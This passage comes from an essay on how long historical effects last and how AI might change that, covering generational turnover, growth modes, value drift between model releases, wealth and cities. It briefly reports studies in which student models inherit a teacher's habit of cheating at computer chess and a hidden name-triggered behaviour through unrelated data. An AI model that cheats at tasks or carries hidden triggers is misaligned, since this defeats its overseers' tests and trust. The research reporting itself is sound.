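Faster turnover shortens persistence unless fidelity rises enough to offset it. If turnovers came every six months instead of every 25 years, keeping the half-life at 164 years would require raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.998, which means cutting the loss at each turnover from 10% to about 0.2%.

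Software can easily beat that if copying errors are the only problem. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to store detailed values indefinitely without losing information. But people can also decide to change what they copy. Suppose copying preserves 99.99% of a rule at each turnover, but the owner has a 10% chance of scrapping it each time. Then ρ is 0.9999 × 0.9, or just under 0.9. With a turnover every six months, the half-life is 3.3 years, compared with 3,500 years from copying errors alone.

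### Which clock suits which effect?

The formula needs a value for G, and that depends on what carries the effect. The lengths below are rough.

| What turns over | Time per turnover | Effects it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Human generations | 25–30 years | Languages, beliefs and habits that parents teach; family wealth and status |
| Political leaders | 4–8 years for many elected leaders, decades for some autocrats | Policies that depend on who is in office |
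| Equipment and buildings | A few years for computers, decades for power stations | Technical standards and the location of industry |
| The economy, each time it doubles | About 19 years recently | Advantages that shrink as new industries grow up around them |
| AI models | Months to a year or two | The behaviour of AI systems and the decisions people leave to them |
| The experience of a digital mind | Depends on how fast it runs | Opinions that change through learning and reflection |

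The last clock could run extremely fast. If a digital mind ran a thousand times faster than a human one, it would get through 50 years of experience in 18 days. A belief that people typically abandon after decades of thought might not last a month. This applies only if the mind keeps what it learns, since a system that starts afresh for every task doesn't build up the experience that could change its beliefs.

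Human generations overlap, so at any moment most of a population was there ten years earlier and can correct the newcomers. A company, by contrast, can move all its users to a new AI model in a day. So even if humans and AI models pass on traits with the same average fidelity, a trait carried by one widely used model is more likely to disappear everywhere at once than one carried by a human population.

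### Hanson's growth modes

The longest measurement of the pace of economic growth is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). He estimated world output for the past two million years, mostly from population figures, and found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit it well. The simpler of his two models adds the modes together, and the one he prefers also lets each transition between them be sudden or gradual.

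| Growth mode | Doubling time, simpler model | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| A possible next mode | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Hanson got the last row by assuming that the next mode would speed growth up about as much as one of the earlier transitions did. With so few transitions to go on, his figure is closer to an informed guess than a forecast. One calculation with his preferred model put the next mode's arrival in 1976 or 1996. Growth has not moved towards a doubling time of 6.3 years either. World output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its analysis describes growth that speeds up as the economy gets bigger, which wouldn't require separate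 modes.

The choice between years, generations and doublings of world output still matters a great deal if growth speeds up. Voth's comparison of national incomes in 1500 and 1998 implied a half-life of about 430 years. Those five centuries contained about 20 generations and, by Hanson's simpler model, between nine and ten doublings, so the same half-life is 17 generations or about eight doublings.

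The two descriptions fit the past equally well but predict very different futures. If persistence depends on the number of human generations, and people keep having children at the same ages, the half-life stays at 430 years. If persistence depends on the number of doublings, the half-life falls to 33 years with a doubling time of four years, and to about five months with a doubling time of 18 days.

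### How could researchers tell the clocks apart?

Historical data rarely separate years from generations, because human generations have always been about the same length. A persistence study can estimate the yearly rate of decay, r = −ln ρ / G, where ρ is persistence per generation and G is the length of a generation in years. But many combinations of ρ and G give the same r. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where different numbers of generational turnovers happened in the same number of years.

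Suppose that people in one town have children at 25 and people in another at 20, and that ρ is 0.9 in both. After a century, the first town has had four turnovers and retains 66% of an effect, while the second has had five and retains 59%. Most persistence studies could not detect a gap that small. Turnover varies more among leaders, because one country may have had ten presidents in the time another had one dictator, though such countries also differ in many other ways.

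Voigtländer and Voth's study of German towns comes closer to a useful test. The same number of years had passed in every town, but antisemitism faded most where newcomers had replaced more of the population. This favours measuring persistence by population turnover rather than by years, at least for attitudes that families pass on.

AI companies could provide much better evidence, because they release models at different speeds and researchers can ask every version the same questions. If a trait fades with each release, it should disappear sooner from the models of companies that release more often. If it fades with time for some other reason, such as changes in what users want, the number of releases should make little difference.

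Researchers would have to know when each turnover happened, which isn't always obvious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

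### What AI models inherit from each other

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. For example, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and train the student on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than before.

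In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the network before its final training. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that it did not work between different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested more complicated traits, always with a shared base model. Two of their experiments give enough figures to calculate a rough fidelity, which is the student's gain divided by the gap between the teacher and the untrained student.

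| Trait | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% | 0.48 |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 10.9% | 100% | 58.3% | 0.53 |

In a third experiment, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

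If each generation passed on half of a trait, about a thousandth would remain after ten generations, which would take five years if each lasted six months. But these experiments tested only one transfer between models, and nobody knows whether the same share would survive the next transfer. They also measure how much of a trait passes through unrelated data. A developer who wanted to keep a trait would train the new model on it directly, which could preserve far more of it.

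Later work found that transfer does not strictly require teacher and student to share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and found some transfer in every case. With number lists, though, transfer was usually much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated student, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

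Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base model did not consistently help. Developers increasingly use methods like this, so traits may pass between model families more easily than the number experiments suggest.

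Researchers dispute how robust these findings are. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, the usual method, which takes less compute. The effect also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out, against a baseline of 9%. Tang and colleagues found transfer after retraining all the weights, but in a much smaller model. The trait may also change in transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour.

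The values of commercial models also shift between releases. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions, using categories from research on human values. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, later models gave more consistent answers than earlier ones, but successive releases still had different values. A model's values can therefore be a poor guide to its successor's, even when its answers are very consistent.

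The training data may do more than the model itself to carry values forward. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers largely set a model's stance on subjects such as abortion, and that later training on people's preferences between answers barely changed it. If a company reuses its example answers to train new models, the stance could last as long as the dataset does, however often the company replaces the model.

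### Revising the rules on purpose

AI companies also replace the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI rewrote its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

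Some parts of the document changed much more than others. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the absolute limits, or "red lines", were unchanged, and that the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users was essentially the same. OpenAI dropped most of the guidance on style, along with whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. It also moved a rule about controlling side effects to a lower level, where users can override it. Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old one overall.

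The central rules survived intact while many peripheral ones disappeared, a difference that an average fidelity for the whole document would hide. A single revision is also weak evidence about the long run, because a red line that survives each rewrite only half the time could easily have survived one.

The second handover is from the document to the model. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A rule's wording could therefore stay the same for decades while the behaviour it describes changed with every model.

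Companies can also keep old models. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. Anthropic still retires old models from general use, because the cost of running them grows with the number it offers. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

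Stored weights have a fidelity of essentially 1, but a model that nobody runs has little influence. Storage matters mainly because a company that disliked how its models had changed could return to an old one exactly as it was, which no society can do with an earlier generation. A promise to keep the weights depends on the lifetime of the company, which is longer and less certain than the time between models.

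### Would people, laws and buildings keep their old clocks?

One objection to counting in six-month generations is that however fast AI models are replaced, children will still take about 20 years to grow up, legislatures will still need votes to repeal laws, and cities will still have most of the same streets. If such things carry most historical effects, the old half-lives should hold. A ten-year AI transition is 0.4 of a human generation, so an effect with a fidelity of 0.9 per generation would keep 96% of its strength.

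This argument is strong for effects that families pass on, and the grandchildren of China's old elite show how much a family can pass on despite an upheaval. It is weaker when AI systems take over part of the transmission, because the result then depends on how transmission by families and by AI systems combines. For example, if both families and AI models pass on 90% of an effect at each turnover, and turnover takes 25 years for families and six months for AI models, then after ten years 96% of what families carry remains, but only 12% of what AI models carry.

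If families and AI models each carry half of an effect independently, 54% of the whole is left after ten years and 41% after fifty, nearly all of it through families, so how long the effect lasts depends mainly on the slower carrier. But some effects need every carrier to work, and these fade at least as fast as the fastest carrier. For example, a law might stay on the books while AI systems take over its enforcement. If the statute's strength fades as slowly as what families carry, and enforcement fades with each new model, the law's effect after ten years is 0.96 × 0.12, or about 12% of what it was.

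Sources of persistence that change slowly now might also speed up or slow down. *AGI and Lock-in* lists human immortality among the developments that could stabilise the world's values, because it would reduce the drift that comes with each new generation. Robots could rebuild roads and power stations much sooner than people would have, and legislators with AI drafters could amend laws more often. A source of persistence can also stop mattering even if it still changes at its old rate, as fertile soil did in the Americas.

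## Can estimates from one technological era be used in another?

Even with the right measure of time, a historical rate might not apply to a world with advanced AI. Every published estimate comes from particular places and a particular period, after a particular kind of event, and may hold only under those conditions. This problem of external validity exists without AI, since researchers can get a different answer by measuring the same town ten years later.

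### Which places does an estimate describe?

Bisin and Moro (2021), in *LATE for History*, introduce the problem with an example about schooling. Where students may leave school at a certain age, those born late in the year start younger, so they have had more schooling by the time they can leave. Economists have used birth dates as an instrumental variable to estimate how much an extra year of school raises earnings. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it adds 10% for the more able half of students and 4% for the rest, an average of 7%. The more able students stay on whenever they were born, so birth dates affect the schooling only of those who leave as soon as they can. The method therefore gives an estimate of 4%.

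Economists call this a local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect among the cases that the instrument changed. It can differ a lot from the average among all cases.

Bisin and Moro apply the idea to the study of the slave trades and trust, which used distance from the coast as its instrument. In their model, an ethnic group takes part in the slave trade if it gains more from the trade than from keeping trust intact. Suppose that trust is worth 2 to some groups and 6 to others, and that the trade is worth 4 far from the coast and 8 near it. Groups that value trust at 2 take part wherever they live, while those that value it at 6 take part only near the coast, so distance affects only the second kind of group. Trust probably also lasts longest where it is most useful. If the groups affected by distance kept 60% of a change in trust, the others kept 20%, and the two kinds were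 equally common, the study's estimate would be 60% but the average would be 40%.

The bias can also go the other way. The study of self-government in medieval Italy used whether a city had a bishop as its instrument, because bishops helped citizens agree to govern themselves. Cities with the most to gain from cooperation may have become self-governing even without a bishop. The estimate would then describe cities that gained less, where civic habits probably faded faster. These are only models, and nobody has measured how much each group or city valued trust. But they show that a study can have no statistical mistakes and still give a persistence rate that is wrong for most places.

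A study without an instrumental variable also describes a selected group. Bisin and Moro point out that the German towns with pogroms during the Black Death were not a random sample. If hostility had to be strong to start a pogrom, and strong hostility lasts longer, we can learn little from those towns about how fast milder hostility fades.

Persistence estimates also depend on what happened after the original cause. Colonial institutions greatly affected incomes only once industry arrived, so an estimate of that effect reflects both the institutions and the Industrial Revolution. Bisin and Moro warn that the effect could have been different if later events had been different. The AI transition would be another such event, and estimates made before it can't include its influence.

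### Effects that disappear and return

Whether a study finds any effect can depend on when the effect is measured. During the Second World War, German troops in Greece massacred civilians and burned villages in reprisal for partisan attacks. In *Collective Remembrance and Private Choice*, Fouka and Voth (2022) identified 400 towns that suffered reprisals and tracked car sales in 51 Greek prefectures from 2008 to 2014. They used newspaper articles to measure monthly conflict between the Greek and German governments.

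Before the Greek debt crisis, German brands had about 26% of the market, and their share was higher in prefectures that had suffered reprisals. Then Germany insisted on harsh spending cuts in return for rescue loans. When the conflict was at its worst, the German share fell by 4 percentage points more in a prefecture with average exposure to reprisals than in one with none, and by 17 points more in the most exposed prefecture. Parties critical of Germany had done equally well everywhere before the crisis, but afterwards they gained much more in places that had suffered reprisals.

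The fall in German car sales remained when Fouka and Voth left out luxury cars, and people in the affected towns were also less likely to name a German car as their ideal one. Both findings suggest that the fall wasn't just the result of a deeper recession in those prefectures reducing sales of expensive cars. A researcher measuring persistence from car sales in 2008 would have found no sign of resentment after about 65 years, and might have concluded that the effect had faded.

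In Ukraine, the effect of the 1932–34 famine on opposition to Moscow changed direction several times. The famine killed more than three million people after Soviet officials confiscated food from villages that had missed their grain quotas. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) compared 386 districts, using bad weather in 1931 and 1932 as an instrument for how many people died. The table shows how much opposition to Moscow changed, in standard deviations, when the famine death rate doubled.

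| Years | Measure of opposition | Moscow's power to punish it | Effect of doubling famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Scarcity of pro-Soviet partisan camps | Mostly weak | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Votes against the only candidate | Strong | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties | Weak | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protests under a pro-Russian president | Weak | +0.50 |

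The effect sizes are not strictly comparable because the measures differ, but even the two based on votes have opposite signs. Rozenas and Zhukov's explanation is that the famine left people both resentful and afraid of Moscow, so they acted on their resentment only when Moscow could not punish them.

Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence*, a review by Vasiliki Fouka, adds a case from Germany. Areas that had supported the Nazis in 1933 voted more for the far-right party AfD, but only after 2017, when the party had moved from economic conservatism to nationalism. The review also describes the Ukrainian famine areas as less anti-Russian again today. Rozenas and Zhukov's own 2017 survey supports this at most for places that pro-Russian separatists had recently controlled. Elsewhere in eastern Ukraine, people who had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to the separatists than others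 were.

We can add this to the decay formula by distinguishing the share of a memory or attitude that survives from its visible effect. If the surviving share is e^(−rt), the visible effect is a(t) × e^(−rt), where a(t) measures how strongly current conditions bring the memory or attitude out. Suppose resentment has a half-life of 100 years, so 64% of it is left after 65 years. The visible effect is then zero if a is 0 and 64% if a is 1, and it reverses if a is negative, as in Ukraine after the war. Estimating r from the visible effect alone would give a different answer for each value of a, even though the true rate is the same.

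A vanished effect can return only if something has preserved it. The Greek government has recognised 104 "martyr" towns, and German car sales fell further in prefectures with more of them. Recognition had similar effects on people born in a town and people who had moved there, which suggests that memorials and public ceremonies, and not only families, preserved the memory. Researchers who find no visible effect can look for anything that might be preserving it before they conclude that it has gone. An effect that seems to have disappeared before the AI transition could return afterwards if whatever preserves it survives and conditions change.

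### What would have to stay the same

For a historical rate to hold after the AI transition, three things would have to stay roughly the same:

- the channels that carry the effect, and how accurately they do so
- the hazards, meaning the yearly risk of something that ends the effect outright, such as a conquest or the repeal of a law
- the speed of turnover

Adding the yearly hazard, h, to the rate of decay from turnover gives the total decay rate:

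r = −ln ρ / G + h

The table starts from an invented historical effect and shows what happens when these conditions change.

| Change | ρ | G | h | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 25 years | 0.5% | 75 years |
| Faster turnover | 0.9 | 5 years | 0.5% | 27 years |
| Lower hazard | 0.9 | 25 years | 0.05% | 147 years |
| More accurate channel | 0.999 | 25 years | 0.5% | 138 years |
| More accurate channel and lower hazard | 0.999 | 25 years | 0.05% | 1,284 years |

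A historian who had measured only the 75-year half-life could not predict any of the other results. Perfect transmission with a hazard of 0.92% a year would produce the same half-life, and in that case faster turnover would make no difference.

Even in the recent past, conditions have varied enough to change results. Rosenzweig and Udry (2020), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, found that the returns to farm investment in India and Ghana, and to schooling in Indonesia, fluctuated significantly over time within the same populations. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, used census data from around the world to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times. The experiment used the sex of a family's first children to study family size and parents' work. When they predicted the result in one setting from the results in others, information about the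 setting as a whole reduced their errors more than information about the individuals in it.

This kind of prediction works best when the new setting resembles some of the old ones. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that the future will always include conditions that no past study covered. Governments could once use censorship to secure favourable news coverage, but this worked less well once enough people had camera phones and internet access. Studies of censorship done before smartphones existed could not have accounted for them. Similarly, no persistence study includes a society in which AI does most of the work, so statisticians can't correct for the difference by giving more weight to similar societies.

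Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) think that a later version of Munger's argument is too pessimistic. In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, they point out that we trust a light switch to work tomorrow because we understand its mechanism, and that social scientists can study mechanisms too. They also draw on the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that measured relationships change largely because people learn and adapt, which researchers can partly anticipate. If they are right, knowing how parents pass on attitudes could still be useful after the AI transition, even if a half-life of 75 years no longer applied. But the forecast would then come from a theory about families, with the historical rate as only one input.

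### Too few transitions to learn from

Persistence studies cover thousands of towns and dozens of countries, but only two past technological changes, industrialisation and the spread of farming, are comparable in scale to a transformation by advanced AI. Farming began thousands of years before written records, so nearly all the detailed evidence is about industrialisation.

Studying more towns does not increase the number of technological transitions in the data. Suppose historical effects faded by 1% a year in both the farming and industrial eras, but lost 60% of their strength during the transition between them. A researcher could measure the 1% rate very precisely within each era and still not know about the 60% loss.

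We could learn little from two transitions, even with perfect records of both. If a kind of effect had survived both, with the same independent chance each time, that chance could still be as low as 22%, because an effect with a 22% chance would survive both about 5% of the time. The evidence from industrialisation is also mixed, because industrialisation made fertile soil less important for income and colonial institutions more important.

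### The case for starting with historical rates

The best argument for using historical rates anyway is that they are the only rates anyone has measured. A forecaster who sets them aside has to choose another number, probably from an untested theory about AI, and could easily choose one that supports a favourite project. People who were confident that they would influence the distant future also have a poor record. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that past longtermist efforts are easy to find but successful ones are not. Together with the bombed cities that Thorstad describes, this is a reason to expect effects to fade quickly unless there is specific evidence that they will last.

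The philosopher William MacAskill replies to this kind of argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that civilisation has changed constantly, but says that this need not continue. He compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in one slot.

These comparisons show that a long period of change doesn't rule out a stable end, but they give no reason to expect one. We know a roulette wheel will stop because friction slows it and we have seen other wheels stop. Nobody has seen a civilisation settle permanently, and economic growth, one source of upheaval, has sped up over the long run. MacAskill therefore needs specific reasons to think the causes of change will end. He argues that new technology could stop death from limiting people's control of the future and prevent many of the shocks that upset their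 plans.

Historical rates are therefore a sensible first guess for effects that people will keep carrying in much the same way, at least for the next few decades. They are much weaker evidence about an institution run by AI, because no institution in the historical data was run that way. Someone unsure which situation will apply should assign a probability to each possible rate instead of choosing one.

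### When the rate itself is uncertain

Suppose, for illustration, that an action taken today has a 90% chance of an effect with a half-life of 10 years, a 9% chance of a half-life of 100 years and a 1% chance of a half-life of a million years. The contribution of each half-life to the expected total is its probability multiplied by its total effect-years.

| Half-life | Probability | Total effect-years if this is correct | Contribution to the expected total | Share |
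|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 14 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 100 years | 9% | 144 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 years | 1% | 1,442,695 | 14,427 | 99.8% |

The typical effect has a half-life of 10 years, so only 3% of it is left after 50 years. Yet about 99.8% of the expected effect-years come from the 1% chance that the half-life is a million years.

Averaging the decay rates would hide this. The average rate is 0.063 a year, which implies a half-life of 11 years and a total of 16 effect-years. The correct method is to average how much of the effect remains at each date, which gives a total of about 14,450 effect-years.

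Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved a closely related result about money. Economists use a discount rate to convert future benefits into present values, but nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. Weitzman showed that we should average the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar under each possible rate) rather than the rates. As the date gets more distant, the discount factors for high rates shrink to almost nothing compared with those for low rates, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he used a survey of 2,160 economists to show that their disagreement about the rate makes the effective rate fall significantly over time, even if each economist believes in a constant one.

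The same thing happens to the decay rate in the example, as the possibilities with fast decay drop out.

| Years from now | Expected share left | Effective half-life at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11 years |
| 100 | 5.6% | 104 years |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | about 11,300 years |

AI could shorten typical persistence and lengthen expected persistence at the same time. Suppose that without AI there would be a 90% chance of a 50-year half-life and a 10% chance of a 500-year half-life, giving an expected total of 137 effect-years. If AI changed the probabilities to those in the example, the most likely half-life would fall from 50 years to 10, but the expected total would become about 105 times as large.

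The result depends heavily on how long the stable period lasts. Weitzman noted that if low rates last for a very long time but not forever, his result holds for distant centuries but fails for more distant millennia. Adding a 0.1% chance each year that something ends the effect in the million-year case cuts that case's total from 1.4 million effect-years to about 1,000, and its share of the expected total from 99.8% to 28%.

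The probability matters just as much. If the chance of a million-year half-life were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected total would be about a tenth as large, although 98% of it would still come from that possibility. If the chance were one in a million, the share would be 5%.

All this depends on the probability of an extremely long-lasting effect, which no historical dataset can supply. An effect with a half-life of a million years would lose only about 0.35% of its strength in 5,000 years, roughly the length of written history, so historians could not distinguish it from a permanent one. And if AI is needed to make such an effect possible, its absence from earlier centuries is very little evidence of how likely it is now.

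## Which channels of persistence would AI weaken, and which would it strengthen?

History offers evidence about the channels that carry effects from one century to the next, though we can't use it to estimate how likely an effect is to last a million years. AI would probably affect these channels differently. It could weaken the economic advantages of old cities and inherited skills, while making gaps in wealth and national power last longer. It could also reduce differences in belief between groups, and perhaps preserve whatever beliefs they come to share.

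### The location of cities

A city can outlast its original purpose by a century or more. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns that grew up at portages, where travellers had to carry boats or cargo overland around obstacles such as rapids. Inland tobacco growers unloaded their boats at the falls of the James River in Virginia because ocean-going ships could come no further upstream. Merchants and then financiers set up there, and the site became Richmond. Richmond is still a city, although canals and railways made the portage obsolete in the nineteenth century.

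Many portages lie on the fall line, where rivers in the south-eastern United States drop to the coastal plain. The land on either side is much the same, so Bleakley and Lin could compare each portage with similar places along the same rivers. They found urban areas, including Washington and Philadelphia, at nearly every point where a river crosses the line. These places are denser where the river drains a larger area upstream, which once meant more trade. Their density relative to other places reached its present level in the early twentieth century, after portage had stopped mattering, and has not declined since.

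Old buildings don't seem to explain this. Little of today's housing dates from the days of portage, and old housing makes up a smaller share at the portage sites than at other places in the study. Bleakley and Lin think that people and firms want to be near each other, and that an existing town gives them an obvious place to gather. A town is like a technical standard in that people use it because others already do.

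Cities can also recover from enormous destruction. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) finds that most of the Japanese cities the Allies bombed in the Second World War regained their place in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years. The paper also compares the population density of 39 Japanese regions over 8,000 years, using counts of archaeological sites for the earliest periods. Density in 1998 has a correlation of 0.53 with hunter-gatherer density before 300 BC, 0.60 with density in 725 and 0.76 with density in 1872. The figure for 725 implies a half-life of about 1,700 years. But the paper attributes most of this stability to rivers, coasts and plains, which would have attracted people in any century.

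Towns don't always move to better locations, though. Michaels and Rauch showed in *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018) that French towns stayed on their Roman sites while British ones moved. Today 16 of France's 20 largest cities are on or near the site of a Roman town, compared with only two of Britain's, according to a discussion of the study quoted in *stickiness of cities* (2017). In 1700, 87% of Britain's townspeople lived in towns with access to the sea, compared with 56% of France's. Britain's long coastline probably explains part of this difference. But Michaels and Rauch also found that towns without coastal access grew more slowly in both countries between 1200 and 1800, so the old Roman sites were a real disadvantage.

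In all three studies, people stayed at a site or returned to it as long as they had reasons to cluster and expected others to do the same. Bombs and railways did not remove those reasons, and British towns moved only after town life had collapsed.

AI could remove one of the main reasons firms and workers cluster, which is that they need each other. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if machines can do all work, robot factories could operate even where nobody lives. Production could also move quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into one of them. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and within a year if the return is 100%.

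Data centres need electricity much more than local workers, and American companies are building them in the Gulf states because of the region's oil. The chips inside lose about 30% of their value each year, but the buildings and power connections last longer. If owners keep putting new chips into the same buildings, today's data centres could determine where later industry locates, as portages once did. This becomes less likely if robots can build a power supply cheaply almost anywhere.

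If machines can do nearly all work, where people live could have little to do with where machines produce things. Without jobs to consider, people would have less reason to move to a booming region, but also less reason to stay in a city they dislike. Many would still want to live near friends, family and services that other people provide. Old cities would probably lose their advantage in production, but they might keep their residents for much longer.

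### Skills and upbringing

Skills that parents pass on have mattered economically because most income comes from work. The grandchildren of China's old elite earned more than other people even though the state had taken their families' land. In an economy that paid little for human work, the same upbringing would have helped them much less.

If parents teach their children skills that raise wages by 20%, and wages are 60% of the children's income, the skills raise their total income by 12%. If wages fall to 5% of income, the same skills raise it by only 1%, even though the parents have passed on just as much. Trammell and Patel expect children's wealth to depend almost entirely on how much their parents own per child and what share of it they pass on.

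Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, is less sure that wages will shrink so much. He told Patel in an interview that people value some services partly because a human provides them. A doctor might leave all the paperwork to AI, for example, but still deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. Imas described an experiment in which people would pay much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. The price of the human print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, while the price of the AI print didn't change.

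Trammell replied that new products could absorb people's spending instead. A medieval Mongolian predicting the effects of automation might have expected everyone to have enough yogurt, yurts and transport, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. People actually bought things that nobody in medieval Mongolia could have imagined, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

Imas says that economists lack the data to settle this, because nobody has measured across many jobs how much people would pay to keep a human involved. If they would pay enough, social skills would keep their value, and children learn many of those at home. The habit of saving might become more valuable even if Trammell is right. Where almost all income comes from capital, people who save more eventually own more, so a family that taught its children to save could stay ahead for generations.

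AI could also change what children learn. A tutor or companion that talks to a child for hours a day might take over some of the teaching that parents, relatives and neighbours used to do. Suppose parents pass on 90% of whatever makes their family different. With generations of 25 years, that difference has a half-life of 164 years. If 40% of a child's upbringing instead comes from an AI tutor that treats all children alike, parents pass on only 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the difference, and the half-life falls to 28 years.

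The opposite could happen if parents choose the tutor's values. A religious community could use a tutor that constantly teaches its doctrine and steers children away from rival ideas. If this raised fidelity from 90% to 98%, the half-life would increase to about 860 years. We can't yet say which outcome is more likely, because no generation taught by AI from early childhood has raised its own children.

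### Ownership

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow over generations until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

In the past, capital needed workers. As the rich accumulated more machines and buildings per worker, each extra one earned less, while workers earned more because they had better equipment. Both effects limited how much the accumulation of wealth increased inequality.

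Whether this continues depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. In a standard model, if capital per worker grows by a factor of k and technology stays the same, the ratio of capital income to wages is multiplied by k^((σ − 1)/σ). Suppose capital initially earns 40% of all income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 6%, but if σ is 2, it rises to about 68%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the United States, capital has not been a close substitute for labour. They expect σ to rise above 1 once robots and AI can do nearly every job.

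An invented example shows how wages affect old gaps in wealth. One family starts with $1 million and another with $100,000. Both earn the same wage, and each saves a fixed share of its total income, including its return on wealth.

| Yearly wage | Return on wealth | Richer family saves | Poorer family saves | Wealth ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 2.8 to 1 |
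| $50,000 | 5% | 40% | 20% | 5.4 to 1 |
| $10,000 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 6.0 to 1 |
| None | 5% | 20% | 20% | 10 to 1 |
| None | 5% | 40% | 20% | 16 to 1 |
| None | 20% | 40% | 20% | 66 to 1 |

In the first row, the poorer family narrows the gap because its savings from wages are large compared with its wealth. Measured by the logarithm of the wealth ratio, the gap halves in about 38 years. With a wage of $10,000, it never halves, because the ratio levels off at 4 to 1. With no wages, the gap never shrinks if both families save equally, and it grows if the richer family saves more.

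The rich tend to save more, and they often earn higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing companies accept money only from large private investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Inequality is already high. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

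Families have also lost fortunes by spending them, and trusts that limit what heirs can spend could prevent this. If human work earned almost nothing, anyone who did lose a fortune would have little chance of earning another. China's old elite recovered through education and work, which would no longer be possible. Both wealth and poverty would therefore become more persistent.

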